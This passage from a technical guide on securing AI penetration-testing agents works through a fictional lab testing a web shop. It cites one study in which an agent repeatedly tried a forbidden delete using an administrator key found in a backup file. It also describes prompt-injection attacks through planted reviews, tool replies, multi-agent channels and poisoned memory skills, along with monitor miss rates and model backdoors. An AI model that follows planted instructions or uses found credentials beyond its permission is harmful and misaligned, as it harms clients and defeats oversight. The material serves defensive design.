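An attacker could get at secrets in 11 of the 12 audited agents. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a worker needs none of those secrets to do its job, so they would keep all keys on the orchestrator and have it make the requests that require one. A lab can go further and put most secrets in a credential broker, a separate service that uses them on the agent's behalf. An attacker who took over the orchestrator could then use those secrets but not copy them.

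Suppose the agent wants to see the order history of the first test customer, which requires a login:

1. The model requests the page in a tool call and names the account "customer-a". This is only a label, and the model never receives the password.

2. The worker sends the web request with the label where the login details would normally go. The egress proxy applies the scope file as usual and hands the request to the broker.

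3. The broker works out which run the request belongs to from the network link it arrived on, because the host gives every worker its own link. The worker therefore needs no password for the broker.

4. The broker looks up the rule for this run. The agent may use customer-a, but only at shop.example.com, only for certain pages and only until 17:00 on Friday. A request to send the same login to any other address fails here.

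5. The broker takes the password from its encrypted store and logs in to the shop. The shop returns a session cookie, a string that identifies a logged-in visitor. The broker adds the cookie to the agent's request and sends it on through the egress proxy.

6. When the page comes back, the broker removes the cookie and any copy of the password before it passes the page to the worker. This step is easy to forget, but websites often renew cookies in their replies, and some error pages repeat the request they received.

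7. The broker logs the run, the label, the page and the result. It leaves out the password and the cookie.

Web traffic is encrypted, so the broker can add a cookie only if the worker's encrypted connection ends at the broker. The lab installs a certificate on the worker so that its browser accepts the broker in place of the shop, and the broker opens its own encrypted connection to the shop. Tests of the shop's own encryption have to bypass the broker, which is possible because they need no login.

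An agent that cannot read a secret can still misuse it through the broker. If a planted review leads the agent to post a thousand abusive reviews as customer-a, the broker will log in for each one. Security engineers call a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none a confused deputy. The broker helps prevent the password from being stolen and used after the run or outside the lab, but during the run it does not block misuse through requests that its rules allow.

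Those rules should therefore describe actions. A rule such as "may view product pages as the employee, at most 200 per hour" leaves much less to misuse than "may use the employee account", which covers everything an employee can do. Removing the dangerous permissions from the account itself is safer still. If Haddad creates a test employee who cannot delete products, a mistake in the broker's rules would not put the catalogue at risk.

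The broker also gathers the secrets in one place, which makes it worth attacking. It should run on its own machine and execute nothing that the model or the worker has written. Project Navi, a company that commented on NIST's paper, proposed a similar division for agents that develop software. In its design, an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged part that carries out approved work each run in a separate container. This design proposal is not evidence that such brokers withstand attack.

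### What a stolen token is worth after an hour and after 90 days

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Suppose one of the lab's tokens for its file server ends up in an error message, and somebody copies it at 10:20 on Tuesday, 12 January. The consequences depend heavily on how long the token was meant to last:

| | 90-day token, issued Monday at 9:00 | One-hour token, issued Tuesday at 10:00 |
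|---|---|---|
| Expires | 11 April, 9:00 | Tuesday, 11:00 |
| Time left for the thief | Almost 89 days | 40 minutes |
| Lab notices the leak on Wednesday morning | Lab must revoke the token everywhere | Token has already expired |
| Someone finds the error message in a backup in February | Token still works | Token is useless |
| Opponent controls a program that can request tokens | Opponent keeps using the token | Opponent requests a new one every hour |

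The 90-day token stays valid for 86 days after the engagement ends. Revoking it may not end access, because many services check a token's signature and expiry date themselves without contacting the login server. These services keep accepting a revoked token unless someone notifies them. Kasselman and colleagues describe a standard way to send such notices, but each service has to support it.

Forty minutes is still long enough for a program to copy every file the token gives access to. As the last row shows, a short lifetime also does not remove an opponent who is still inside the system. The login server has to check the agent again at every renewal and refuse to renew the token once Lindqvist has stopped the run.

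Short-lived tokens need to be renewed automatically, because an eight-hour run uses eight one-hour tokens for each service. If the login server fails, the agent loses access within the hour. This is acceptable for a test, and better than access that nobody can revoke.

A stronger remedy is to bind the token to a private key. The agent must prove that it holds the key with each request or connection, so a copied token is useless on its own. Kasselman and colleagues prefer such credentials and call fixed API keys (the long strings that many online services issue in place of passwords) unsuitable for agents, because they last too long, are hard to replace and do not identify who is using them. But many outside services offer nothing better. API Evangelist's *WIMSE* reports that only 13 providers in its catalogue of online services declared support for one common form of key-bound connection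 in August 2026. The lab will probably have to keep some fixed keys, for example for a commercial scanner. It should store them in the broker and replace them after each engagement.

### Passwords the agent finds on the client's systems

A broker can hide only the secrets that the lab put into it. On Tuesday the agent opens a configuration file on one of the shop's servers that contains two passwords, one for the order database and one for the shop's account with the payment provider. The worker now has both. If the orchestrator detects the passwords, it can replace them with labels before the model reads the output.

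The orchestrator stores the two passwords in the broker, grants no permission to use them, and alerts Lindqvist. She decides what to do with each one based on the system it opens.

The order database's address is in scope, but logging in with a password found on the server counts as exploiting a weakness, which the scope file allows only with approval and during office hours. If Lindqvist approves, the broker logs in once, records what the account is allowed to do and logs out, which is enough to prove the finding. Reading customer records needs separate approval and is limited to five records.

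The payment provider is out of scope, so nobody tries that password, even to see whether it works, because a successful login would be unauthorised access to another company's system. Lindqvist calls Haddad the same day so that he can change the password. The lab's report can say that the file exposed a password for the payment account without claiming that the password was valid.

People reuse passwords, so a tester would want to try the database password on the shop's administration page too. The scope file mentions default passwords but not discovered ones, and its rule is to refuse anything unlisted. Lindqvist can ask Haddad to consent to a new version of the file that permits a few attempts on named accounts.

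These rules restrict the broker but not the worker, so a program on the worker that has read the database password can try it directly. The egress proxy will allow the connection because the address is in scope. In that case, the lab depends on checks of individual commands and on Haddad changing the password quickly. The proxy still protects the payment provider, whatever the agent has read.

Copies of a found password accumulate in the worker's files, the agent's notes, the orchestrator's logs and possibly the model provider's records. Pasquini and colleagues list stored logs among the things an opponent would want to steal, since they may contain credentials from earlier operations. The lab's report should give the password's location and perhaps its last two characters. The lab deletes its own copies once Haddad confirms the finding. He should still change both passwords, because the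 lab cannot prove that every copy is gone.

### Test accounts from the client

Haddad also deliberately gives the agent passwords. For the shop, a useful set is two customer accounts and one employee account. With two customer accounts, the agent can check whether one customer can open the other's orders. This fault is common in web shops, and a single account could not reveal it without touching a real customer's data.

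Haddad should create these accounts for the test and fill them with invented data. Borrowing an employee's account would bring back the problems of Lindqvist's login, this time on the client's side. He should enter the passwords directly into the broker through a page that the lab sets up, and keep them out of email, the scope file and the agent's instructions. RedAmon's shared key exposed stored conversations that included credentials users had typed into the chat. If the shop's employees also need a code from a phone to log in, the broker can generate it for the test employee, so Haddad does not have to switch that protection off.

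Hiding the login interferes with some tests. The agent has to see the shop's session cookies to find out whether they are predictable or still work after the customer logs out. The lab can let the worker hold the two test customers' cookies, which give access only to invented orders. It should not make this exception for the employee account, which gives access to real products and perhaps real customers. The exception changes the lab's rule from the worker holding no secrets to it holding none whose theft would matter, and Lindqvist should record it.

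On the last day, Haddad deletes the three accounts and ends their sessions, which the lab cannot do for him. The agent may have registered other accounts through the shop's sign-up page, so the lab should give him a list of any that appear in its logs. An overlooked account might keep working for years.

### Which standards are final

A lab can build everything described above on established standards and guidance, although none of these documents was written for AI agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has published OAuth 2.0, the common framework for delegating access, as well as a format for its tokens and advice on their security. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guidance on passing proof of identity from one system to another, became final in July 2025.

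The work specific to agents is still in draft. Booth and colleagues' paper of February 2026 describes a project that NIST might carry out, and gives no instructions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses and a demonstration project is planned, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by co-author Galluzzo (2026). That month, NIST's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offered a summary of the responses and still invited comments (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI). A related NIST document, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), came out as a first public draft in December 2025, and no final version appeared to be public a year later.

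An IETF working group on the identity of running software adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues in September 2026 and replaced it with a draft under a new name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a good deal. Most of the proposal's authors work for companies that sell identity or security products. The proposal also depends on other unfinished documents. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven active drafts from the group in June, and API Evangelist reported later in the year that none had become a standard. Carleton's text is an individual draft that no group had adopted when it appeared in August. SPIFFE, an older system for giving running programs an identity, is already widely used and supplies much of what the IETF group is trying to standardise.

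NIST's first project would cover agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use, but not agents that arrive from outside. The lab controls its agent but not the shop's systems, so even a finished NIST guide might not help Haddad recognise the agent. For now, he can rely on the test accounts and on the lab's promise to send all its traffic from a fixed internet address. Without that address, the shop's security staff could not tell the lab's attack from a real one that started in the same week.

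## Limiting what the model sees

A credential broker keeps passwords from the model, but during the shop engagement the agent mostly reads other things, such as scan results, web pages, error messages and perhaps source code. The lab has two reasons to limit this material. First, it owes the shop confidentiality, and if another company runs the model, that company receives everything the model reads. Second, some of the text comes from strangers, who can use it to steer the agent.

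A measure that serves one of these aims may not help with the other. Replacing the shop's name with a label doesn't stop a planted instruction on the same page from working. Running the model on the lab's own server keeps the shop's data in the building, but a hostile product review can still mislead the agent.

### Sorting the shop's data

Details of a network's weaknesses need protection as well as customer records, though this is less obvious. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) points out that when an agent using a hosted model finds a way into a network, the provider's computers receive a description of it. Information about an unrepaired weakness is then outside the client's control.

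*WiFiPenTester* (2026) describes a tool for testing wireless networks with a strict policy for the model that helps write its reports. The model gets no client identifiers, raw recordings of network traffic or cryptographic keys, and no cracked password in readable form. Writing a report takes less detail than choosing the next step of an attack, so the shop's lab can't withhold quite as much. It could sort the material like this:

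| Material | Decision | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the shop, its staff and its sites | Replace | A label such as client-1 or person-1 |
| Network addresses | Replace | A label such as host-1, marked as in or out of scope |
| Passwords, keys and session cookies | Withhold, except the test customers' cookies | A label that the credential broker recognises |
| Customers' personal data | Summarise | The number of records and the kinds of field |
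| Source code | Send excerpts, if Haddad agrees | The functions the current task concerns, after a search for secrets |
| Unpublished vulnerabilities | Send what the current step needs | Technical details while the agent works on the weakness, then only a finding number |
| Software versions, open ports, standard error messages | Send | The original values |

A summary protects customers only if the hosted model does not write it, because the model would have to read the records first. For the shop, a short program on the orchestrator can count the records and list their fields. A summary such as "five records with name, address and order history" is enough to judge how serious the exposure is.

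Vulnerabilities are the hardest details to withhold from a model, because it can't help find a weakness without learning about it. The lab can at least avoid repeating the details in every later request. If the flaw is in software that thousands of other shops also use, replacing the client's name protects very little, and Lindqvist may prefer to finish that work by hand or with a model on the lab's own server.

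### One scan result, before and after replacement

On Monday the worker scans two of the shop's addresses. In shortened form, the result is:

```
203.0.113.20   shop.example.com
  443    nginx 1.24.0
         certificate names: shop.example.com, staging.example.com
         page title: Example Shop - contact o.haddad@example.com
203.0.113.21   (no name)
  443    nginx 1.24.0, redirects to pay.example.net
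  5432   PostgreSQL 13.4
```

The orchestrator replaces the identifying parts before it adds the result to the model's input:

```
host-1 (in scope)   shop.domain-1 (in scope)
  443    nginx 1.24.0
         certificate names: shop.domain-1, staging.domain-1 (not in scope)
         page title: client-1 - contact person-1
host-2 (in scope)   (no name)
  443    nginx 1.24.0, redirects to outside-1 (not in scope)
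  5432   PostgreSQL 13.4
```

A lookup table on the orchestrator pairs each label with its original value. If the model requests a more detailed check of port 5432 on host-2, the orchestrator puts 203.0.113.21 into the command, and the worker runs it. The orchestrator then replaces the address in the output with the label. The model has no tool that reads the table.

Each label has to stay the same for the whole engagement so that the model can tell that Monday's scan and Wednesday's error message concern the same machine. The next client gets a new table, so nobody can link two engagements by their labels. The lab should assign the labels arbitrarily, not compute them from the addresses. If the labels were hashes of IPv4 addresses, an ordinary computer could recover the addresses by hashing all of the about 4.3 billion possibilities and looking for matches.

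Searching for "example.com" and replacing it misses the name in a screenshot, a compressed file or text that the server has encoded. The model can also get round the search, deliberately or by accident, by having the worker print a page in encoded form. The lab can therefore guarantee that the shop's name never reaches the provider only if the model receives output with fixed fields from the worker instead of free text. Many scanners can write their results in a structured format, from which the orchestrator copies the port, product and version and drops everything it does not recognise.

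Even perfect replacement leaves clues to a company's identity. A provider's employee, or a model with a search tool, could find the shop by searching for an unusual product description. A rare combination of software may also identify a company, and the provider knows which lab sent the request and when.

The agent also loses clues that a human tester would use. A server called "staging" is often a forgotten copy with weaker protection, so the orchestrator in the example leaves such generic words in place. Machines with neighbouring addresses are often related, but the labels host-1 and host-2 don't show whether two addresses are neighbours. Employees build passwords from the company's name, which the model doesn't know, but it can propose a pattern such as "client-1 followed by the year" and the orchestrator can fill in the name. The lab could use invented but realistic addresses instead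 of labels, but these would add false clues. For example, an address from a private range would suggest an internal network.

Labels like host-1 also make a live system look like an exercise, so the agent's instructions should say that the labels stand for real machines with real customers. The lab can measure how much the labels harm the test by running the same tasks on its rehearsal copy with and without them.

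### Hosted models and models in the lab

The lab can buy access to a model over the internet, with or without a promise that the provider stores nothing, or run a model itself:

| Arrangement | Who handles the readable text | What may remain afterwards | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, standard terms | The provider | Whatever the terms let the provider store | The shop's data may outlast the engagement on another company's systems |
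| Hosted model, no-retention terms | The provider, while it computes the answer | Whatever the contract exempts | The lab cannot verify the deletion |
| Model on the lab's own server | The lab | Logs and caches on that server | The lab has to secure the server and cannot use models that developers offer only as a service |

No-retention terms shorten the time during which data held by the provider could be stolen or obtained by court order, but the data still leaves the lab. Since terms differ between products and change often, the lab should find out in writing, before the engagement, whether they cover the exact model it will use, uploaded files and cached text. It should also ask whether the provider keeps requests that its misuse filters flag, and whether its staff may read them. The handling of flagged requests matters more to a security lab than to most customers, because much of the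 lab's ordinary work looks like misuse.

Haddad has to agree to the arrangement because the data belongs to the shop. Some clients will not be allowed to agree. *WiFiPenTester* notes that government and critical-infrastructure environments generally prohibit sharing data externally, which is why its tool can run entirely with local models. A lab that works under a professional scheme, such as those of the accreditation body CREST or the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, should also check the arrangement against the scheme's current rules on client data. A provider's promise to the lab does not by itself satisfy the lab's duties to the shop.

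Running the model in the lab keeps data away from an outside provider, but the data can still leak. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines llama-server, a popular program for serving models on one's own hardware, when several users with valid keys share one running copy. It considers three ways one user might learn what another has sent. A user might load the saved state of someone else's session, get the model to continue from that state and reveal its content, or time the server's responses to check a guess about how someone else's request began. Timing can confirm the guess because the server answers faster when it has already processed the beginning of a request. A simple remedy for the shop's lab is to start a separate copy of the server for each client and delete the saved state afterward.

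Running a model locally keeps data inside the lab, but the model may still have hidden flaws. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* warns that both open and closed models can contain backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The developer or a third party could have trained one into the model, and running it locally would not reveal this.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes a middle way, a system called Talaria that splits the model's computation between the client and the provider. The steps that handle the client's text run in a protected virtual machine that the client controls. The heavy calculations with the model's weights run on the provider's processors, which receive only masked numbers. The design aims to hide the text from the provider and the weights from the client. It will help the shop's lab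 only if a provider adopts it.

### Keeping hostile text from the model that acts

None of this protects the agent from what it reads. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, his slides for the 2025 Black Hat conference, Brauchler of the security company NCC Group gave the rule that a model deserves exactly as much trust as the least trusted input it has received. One example is an assistant that can look up the weather and buy products. A user asks about the weather, and the weather service replies that it is sunny and that the assistant should buy a certain book a hundred times. The purchase is possible because the model that reads the reply can also spend money.

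An application can take away the purchasing tool while the weather report is in the model's input. That doesn't work for a penetration-testing agent, which constantly reads hostile text and has to keep acting. Brauchler also suggests dividing the work between two models. A low-privilege model reads the untrusted text and has no dangerous tools. A high-privilege model acts, and sees only a placeholder where the text would have been. The only values the application passes between them are ones that can't carry an instruction, such as a number, a choice from a fixed list or a product identifier.

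Suppose the shop's agent wants to know whether the review page handles input safely. The reading model gets the page and fills in a form:

```yaml
input_reappears_on_page: yes | no | unclear
page_executes_submitted_code: yes | no | unclear
error_type: none | database | template | other
number_of_reviews: 0 to 500
full_text: TEXT-17
```

The orchestrator rejects any other value. It stores the page and gives the acting model only the name TEXT-17. The acting model can have the reading model answer another question about TEXT-17, but never sees its content. A review that tells AI agents to send their notes to an outside address reaches only a model that can't send anything. The review could still make the reading model answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes", and the lab would then miss a vulnerability.

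The reading model doesn't need to be very capable, so the lab can run it on its own server. Raw pages then stay in the lab, and a stronger hosted model plans the test from the completed forms. This helps keep the pages confidential and protect the hosted model from hostile text.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the more general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle. In one, a separate model reads each document, so a hostile review, for example, can affect its own assessment but not those of other reviews. The case closest to a security lab is an agent that writes software, where a reading model reduces outside documentation to a formal list of functions, with names limited to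 30 characters, for example. Very few planted instructions would survive this, but the agent also loses all explanations and examples.

A lab might prefer to keep the text and filter out the planted instructions, but *AutoDojo* (2026) shows how that can fail. Its attacker is a language model that gets six rounds to improve a planted text and learns only how often each version succeeded. With an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped all the standard attacks, but the improved ones succeeded 28.0% of the time. With another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. GPT-4o-mini is an old and easily misled model, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash the improved attacks succeeded only 4.6% of the time with PIGuard in place. Still, a filter has to recognise hostile wording, which an attacker can keep changing, while a form field that accepts only a number doesn't have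 this weakness.

### Fixing the plan before reading

An agent can also decide what to do before it reads anything hostile. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. It writes down two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address, before carrying them out. A planted calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

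The best-known elaboration of this idea is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025). As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a small program in a restricted form of Python. For the shop, this might be:

```python
page = fetch("shop.domain-1", "/contact")
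address = reader("Find the support address", page)
save_note("Support contact", address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The second line calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value. The privileged model never sees that value, so text on the page can't make it add a line to the program.

The value can still be false. If the program's last line sent a message to the address it had found, a hostile page could supply the attacker's address, and the message would go to the attacker without any change to the plan. CaMeL therefore attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the record against rules the lab has written. For example, a rule could allow a value from a web page to go into a note but never to be used as a destination.

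These guarantees can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL, though without rules for individual values. One agent read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary to be sent to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as harmless data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

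The shop's lab would have the same problem if a scanning agent described its results in a request to a reporting agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues solve it with two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. Their interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel.

Writing the plan before the work begins also lets software check it as a whole. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a diagram of all the paths it could take and test each path against rules about the order of steps. For the shop, one rule could be that no path reaches an exploit without first passing an approval. If a plan fails, the checker returns the offending path and the privileged model repairs the plan.

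*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) deliberately leaves out such repairs. Its planner gets one attempt per request, and a rejected plan ends the task. Girrens and Wang argue that a planner could otherwise keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed the checker. This limit seems too strict when the rules are complete, because any plan that passes them is then acceptable, however many attempts it took. But a lab that suspects gaps in its rules has reason to limit attempts.

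### What the separation costs

The protection is strong in tests, and so is the loss of useful work:

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent, tested by Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.2%, compared with 12.9% without it | 21.6 percentage points fewer, on a separate set of tasks |
| The same with separate channels | 0.0% | A further 3.2 points fewer |
| SPA, single requests | 0.0% | 29.0%, compared with 53.0% without its checks on data |
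| SPA, series of related requests | 0.2% | 35.3%, compared with 62.5% |

The averages from Peters-Gill and colleagues cover five models that differ widely. Without CaMeL, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time and attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost only 13.4 points on average when each agent used CaMeL, but they also had the least to gain from it. The researchers warn that the zero for GPT-5.5 may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and does not show that the model would withstand attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo*, which used an adaptive attacker, found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but that it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence on four of five models.

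CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured delays roughly 10 to 100 times those of an undefended agent, so a ten-second task would take about 2 to 17 minutes.

None of these tests involved penetration testing. The attacks mostly targeted office work such as email, banking and travel bookings, and Peters-Gill and colleagues measured lost tasks in the maintenance of industrial equipment. A penetration test is probably a worse fit, because a tester rarely knows the next step before seeing the result of the last one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that isolation disrupts tasks of this kind and that most defences can't support them. They are also the riskiest tasks. In *AutoDojo*'s tests of an undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini, standard attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user had specified everything and 87.5% of the time when outside content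 determined what to do, as it would for an instruction like "Find a way into this shop".

For the shop, the lab could therefore use fixed plans for predictable work, such as scanning 256 addresses, recording software versions and assembling the report. To investigate a possible weakness, the agent could plan three or four steps, receive the results as completed forms and plan again. Each new plan gives hostile text another chance to influence the agent, but only through the values a form allows. Some weaknesses show up only in the exact wording of an error message, so the acting model has to read the original. The lab can open a fresh session with only that page and no notes from the rest of the test, and have a person decide what goes back into the main session.

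None of these designs would stop the bait that Pasquini and colleagues used, which contains no instruction. A reading model that correctly reports "backup script available on host-2" passes the bait on in a valid form, and the acting model may then run the script. The lab still depends on the isolated worker to contain the damage.

### Memory between engagements

Nine of the twelve agents in the June audit by Pasquini and colleagues keep some memory from one session to the next. This saves work, since an agent that remembers how it got past a shop's login page doesn't have to rediscover the method. But what it remembers about the shop is confidential. On a later job for another client, the agent might mention the shop's unpatched vulnerability in its report, or an attacker on that client's network might get it to reveal its notes.

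Memory also lets planted text cause harm later. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves an invoice's details on Monday, including a bank account that an attacker put there. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before, and the money goes to the attacker, even though nothing the agent read that day was hostile.

RedAmon, a security tool, calls its agent's saved instructions "skills". Pasquini and colleagues found that a program on the worker could add a skill of up to 50 kilobytes under any user's name. RedAmon then included the skill's description in the text the model read before every request. If the model chose the skill, the full text became part of the model's basic instructions. The skill stayed in the database through restarts and rebuilds of the software.

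T Y and Nath treat memory poisoning as a separate class of attack. The general problem is older than these tools. NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) warned that an attacker who controls data that another user's model reads can influence what that user gets. In a lab, this means an attacker could influence what the next client gets.

The shop's lab starts each engagement with an empty memory, but the agent needs some record of its own work during the five days. Girrens and Wang's system stores each result with a label for its origin and sensitivity, and shows the planner only a description such as "open ports on host-2, scanned Monday". The plan can use the stored result without the planner reading it, and the label still applies when the result is used later. Trusted software has to write the descriptions, because if the reading model wrote them, an attacker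 could use a hostile page to put instructions in them.

A model can also retain client data through training. A lab that runs its own model may want to train it on past reports so that it writes better ones. nccdavid points out that models can reproduce records from their training data, and the lab cannot delete one client's data from a trained model the way it can delete a file. The lab should not train a model on the shop's findings unless Haddad has agreed.

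Some lessons are worth keeping, for example that a certain scanner misreads the version of a certain web server. After the engagement, Lindqvist can write these down herself in general terms, without copying text from the shop's systems, and add them to the next agent's instructions.

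## Checking commands before they run

An agent can propose a harmful command even if it has read nothing hostile. The isolated worker and the egress proxy do not protect the shop from such a command, so the lab has to check the agent's requests before the worker carries them out.

The safeguards that come with chat models are poorly suited to checking commands. They rely on assumptions about supervision, input and output that don't hold here. An authorised command can also mean almost the same thing as an unauthorised one, a problem T Y and Nath call policy proximity. A request for 5 of the shop's customer records differs from a request for 50,000 by a few digits, and a filter for harmful language has no basis for treating them differently. The model's own safety filters can also refuse attacks that the client has authorised.

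T Y and Nath rated 20 AI testing systems and noted that in every one, the meaning of a generated command remains ambiguous until it runs. They worked from published designs and did not attack the systems, so the ratings don't show how often this ambiguity leads to harm.

### One request and five checks

On Wednesday afternoon the agent has found that text typed into the shop's product search can reach the customer database as a command. It wants to prove this by reading a few records, so it fills in the form for one of the lab's tools:

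```yaml
tool: database_weakness
target: shop.example.com
page: /search
step: read_records     # or show_version, count_records
table: customers
records: 5             # 1 to 5
```

The orchestrator first checks that every field in the request holds a permitted value. The table name may contain only letters, digits and underscores, so it can't carry a second command. If the agent had requested 50 records, the orchestrator would refuse the whole request and return the reason.

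The command checker then looks for the target in the scope file. The egress proxy repeats this check when the connection starts, and only the proxy's check can be relied on to block a connection. The early check is still useful because, under the scope file's rules, the run ends if the worker tries to reach a forbidden address. Catching a mistyped name before then can save the lab an afternoon's work.

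The orchestrator checks whether the method is allowed by using the lab's list, which matches each tool and step to the methods in the scope file. This request counts as exploiting a weakness, which the file allows from 9:00 to 17:00 with approval. It also counts as reading customer data, which needs approval and is limited to five records. Both sets of conditions apply. The orchestrator has to keep a running total of the records read during the engagement, because otherwise a hundred requests for five records each would all pass.

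Next, it checks whether the effect can be undone. Reading leaves the database unchanged, but the lab can't undo having seen five people's addresses. A fake review changes the site, but somebody can delete it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do. Lindqvist should rate each tool this way before the engagement, with help from Haddad, who may know that a test order sends a real parcel. Haddad should also back up the databases and try restoring them on a spare machine, because an untested backup may not work.

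The last check is whether a person needs to decide. Here the scope file requires approval, so the request waits for Lindqvist.

### Typed tools and free shell text

The orchestrator could make these checks because the request had six fields with known meanings. A shell command, by contrast, is text in a programming language, and it can assemble other commands or start a program that starts another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. A checker could open the file, but the file may load a second one. No program can work out what every possible script will do, which is a basic result of computer science. A checker for shell text therefore has to refuse many harmless scripts or let some harmful ones through.

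With a typed tool, the lab writes the command and the model supplies only the values. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to agents that write whole programs. A compiler, the software that checks and translates a program, examines the model's code before any of it runs. It rejects code that uses a tool the surrounding program hasn't made available, so the list of available tools also serves as a list of permissions. In one example, the model's code would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return the wrong kind of value. The compiler rejects all of it, so the balance stays at 100.

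When Zhao and colleagues tried the system on a set of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated programs. The trial didn't test security, and an action can still be unwise when its types are correct. The request for five customer records would pass a type check whether or not anybody had approved it.

### Which limits belong outside the worker

A testing agent can't do without a shell, because many weaknesses call for a command nobody foresaw. But any program the agent starts from the shell can contact the shop without filling in a form. The command checks in the tools that Pasquini and colleagues audited failed because they never saw what the worker did. The lab should therefore enforce each limit outside the worker wherever it can:

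| Limit | Where the lab enforces it | What a hijacked worker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted addresses, names and hours | Egress proxy | Attack the shop during permitted hours |
| Amount of traffic | Egress proxy | Do harm with few requests |
| Use of the shop's test accounts | Credential broker, and the accounts' own permissions | Misuse the pages those accounts can open |
| Access to the lab's files | Operating system and virtual machine | Damage the worker, which the lab can replace |
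| No more than five customer records, no changes to data | Orchestrator's checks and approval gate | Read or change more, if it finds a way into the database |

NVIDIA considers lists of forbidden commands largely redundant once the operating system enforces the limits, but useful as a backup if somebody has misconfigured the sandbox. This view is reasonable for an agent that writes software on a developer's computer. In the shop engagement, the worker's operating system has no control over the shop's database, so the lab still needs command checks for the last row. These checks will stop a confused or overeager agent that uses the forms, but not an attacker who already controls the worker.

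The lab can narrow this gap by setting the egress proxy to accept connections to the database server only from a second worker that runs nothing but typed tools. The search page would still be an indirect route to the database, so Haddad should also set an alarm on the database for unusually large reads.

### Fixed rules and a second model as checker

A fixed rule compares exact values, such as an address or a number of records. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested such a rule on browser agents, using planted text to trick them into granting access to an account. Without a defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 granted access in all ten runs of one version of the test. A gate that compared each approval with the details the user had authorised let through all 73 authorised runs and refused all five approvals for a wrong account. The gate received the correct details directly, so the result doesn't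 cover mistakes in writing the rule.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a file of written rules with a software gate for coding agents. The gate blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps. Agents with a neutral instruction file and no gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Violations were rare, and the study's formal result was "no verdict". In one case, an agent tried a forbidden delete function seven times, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's key from a backup file. The gate blocked each attempt, and the agent openly reported its attempts at the end.

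Fixed rules can miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps. Suppose the agent reads five customer records with approval, saves them in a file called evidence.zip and uploads the file to the lab's code repository, where it is allowed to add files. Each step passes, but colleagues on other projects can now read the customer data. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that records which data each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, which included both this kind and simpler ones. When the monitor blocked actions, the share of cases in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

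A second language model can judge requests that no rule describes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how one such checker works. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into an approval. It doesn't see tool results either, because hostile text arrives in them. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders only what the first has flagged. Anthropic published further measurements in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with much worse results:

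| What the checker had to judge | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions at Anthropic | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Missed 11% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, outside test | Missed 81% |

The 17% represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated an earlier user statement as consent. This may help explain the 81%, since it was unclear in those scenarios what the user had permitted. Machine Heart adds that many risky changes never reached the checker because they were file edits, which the product allows automatically.

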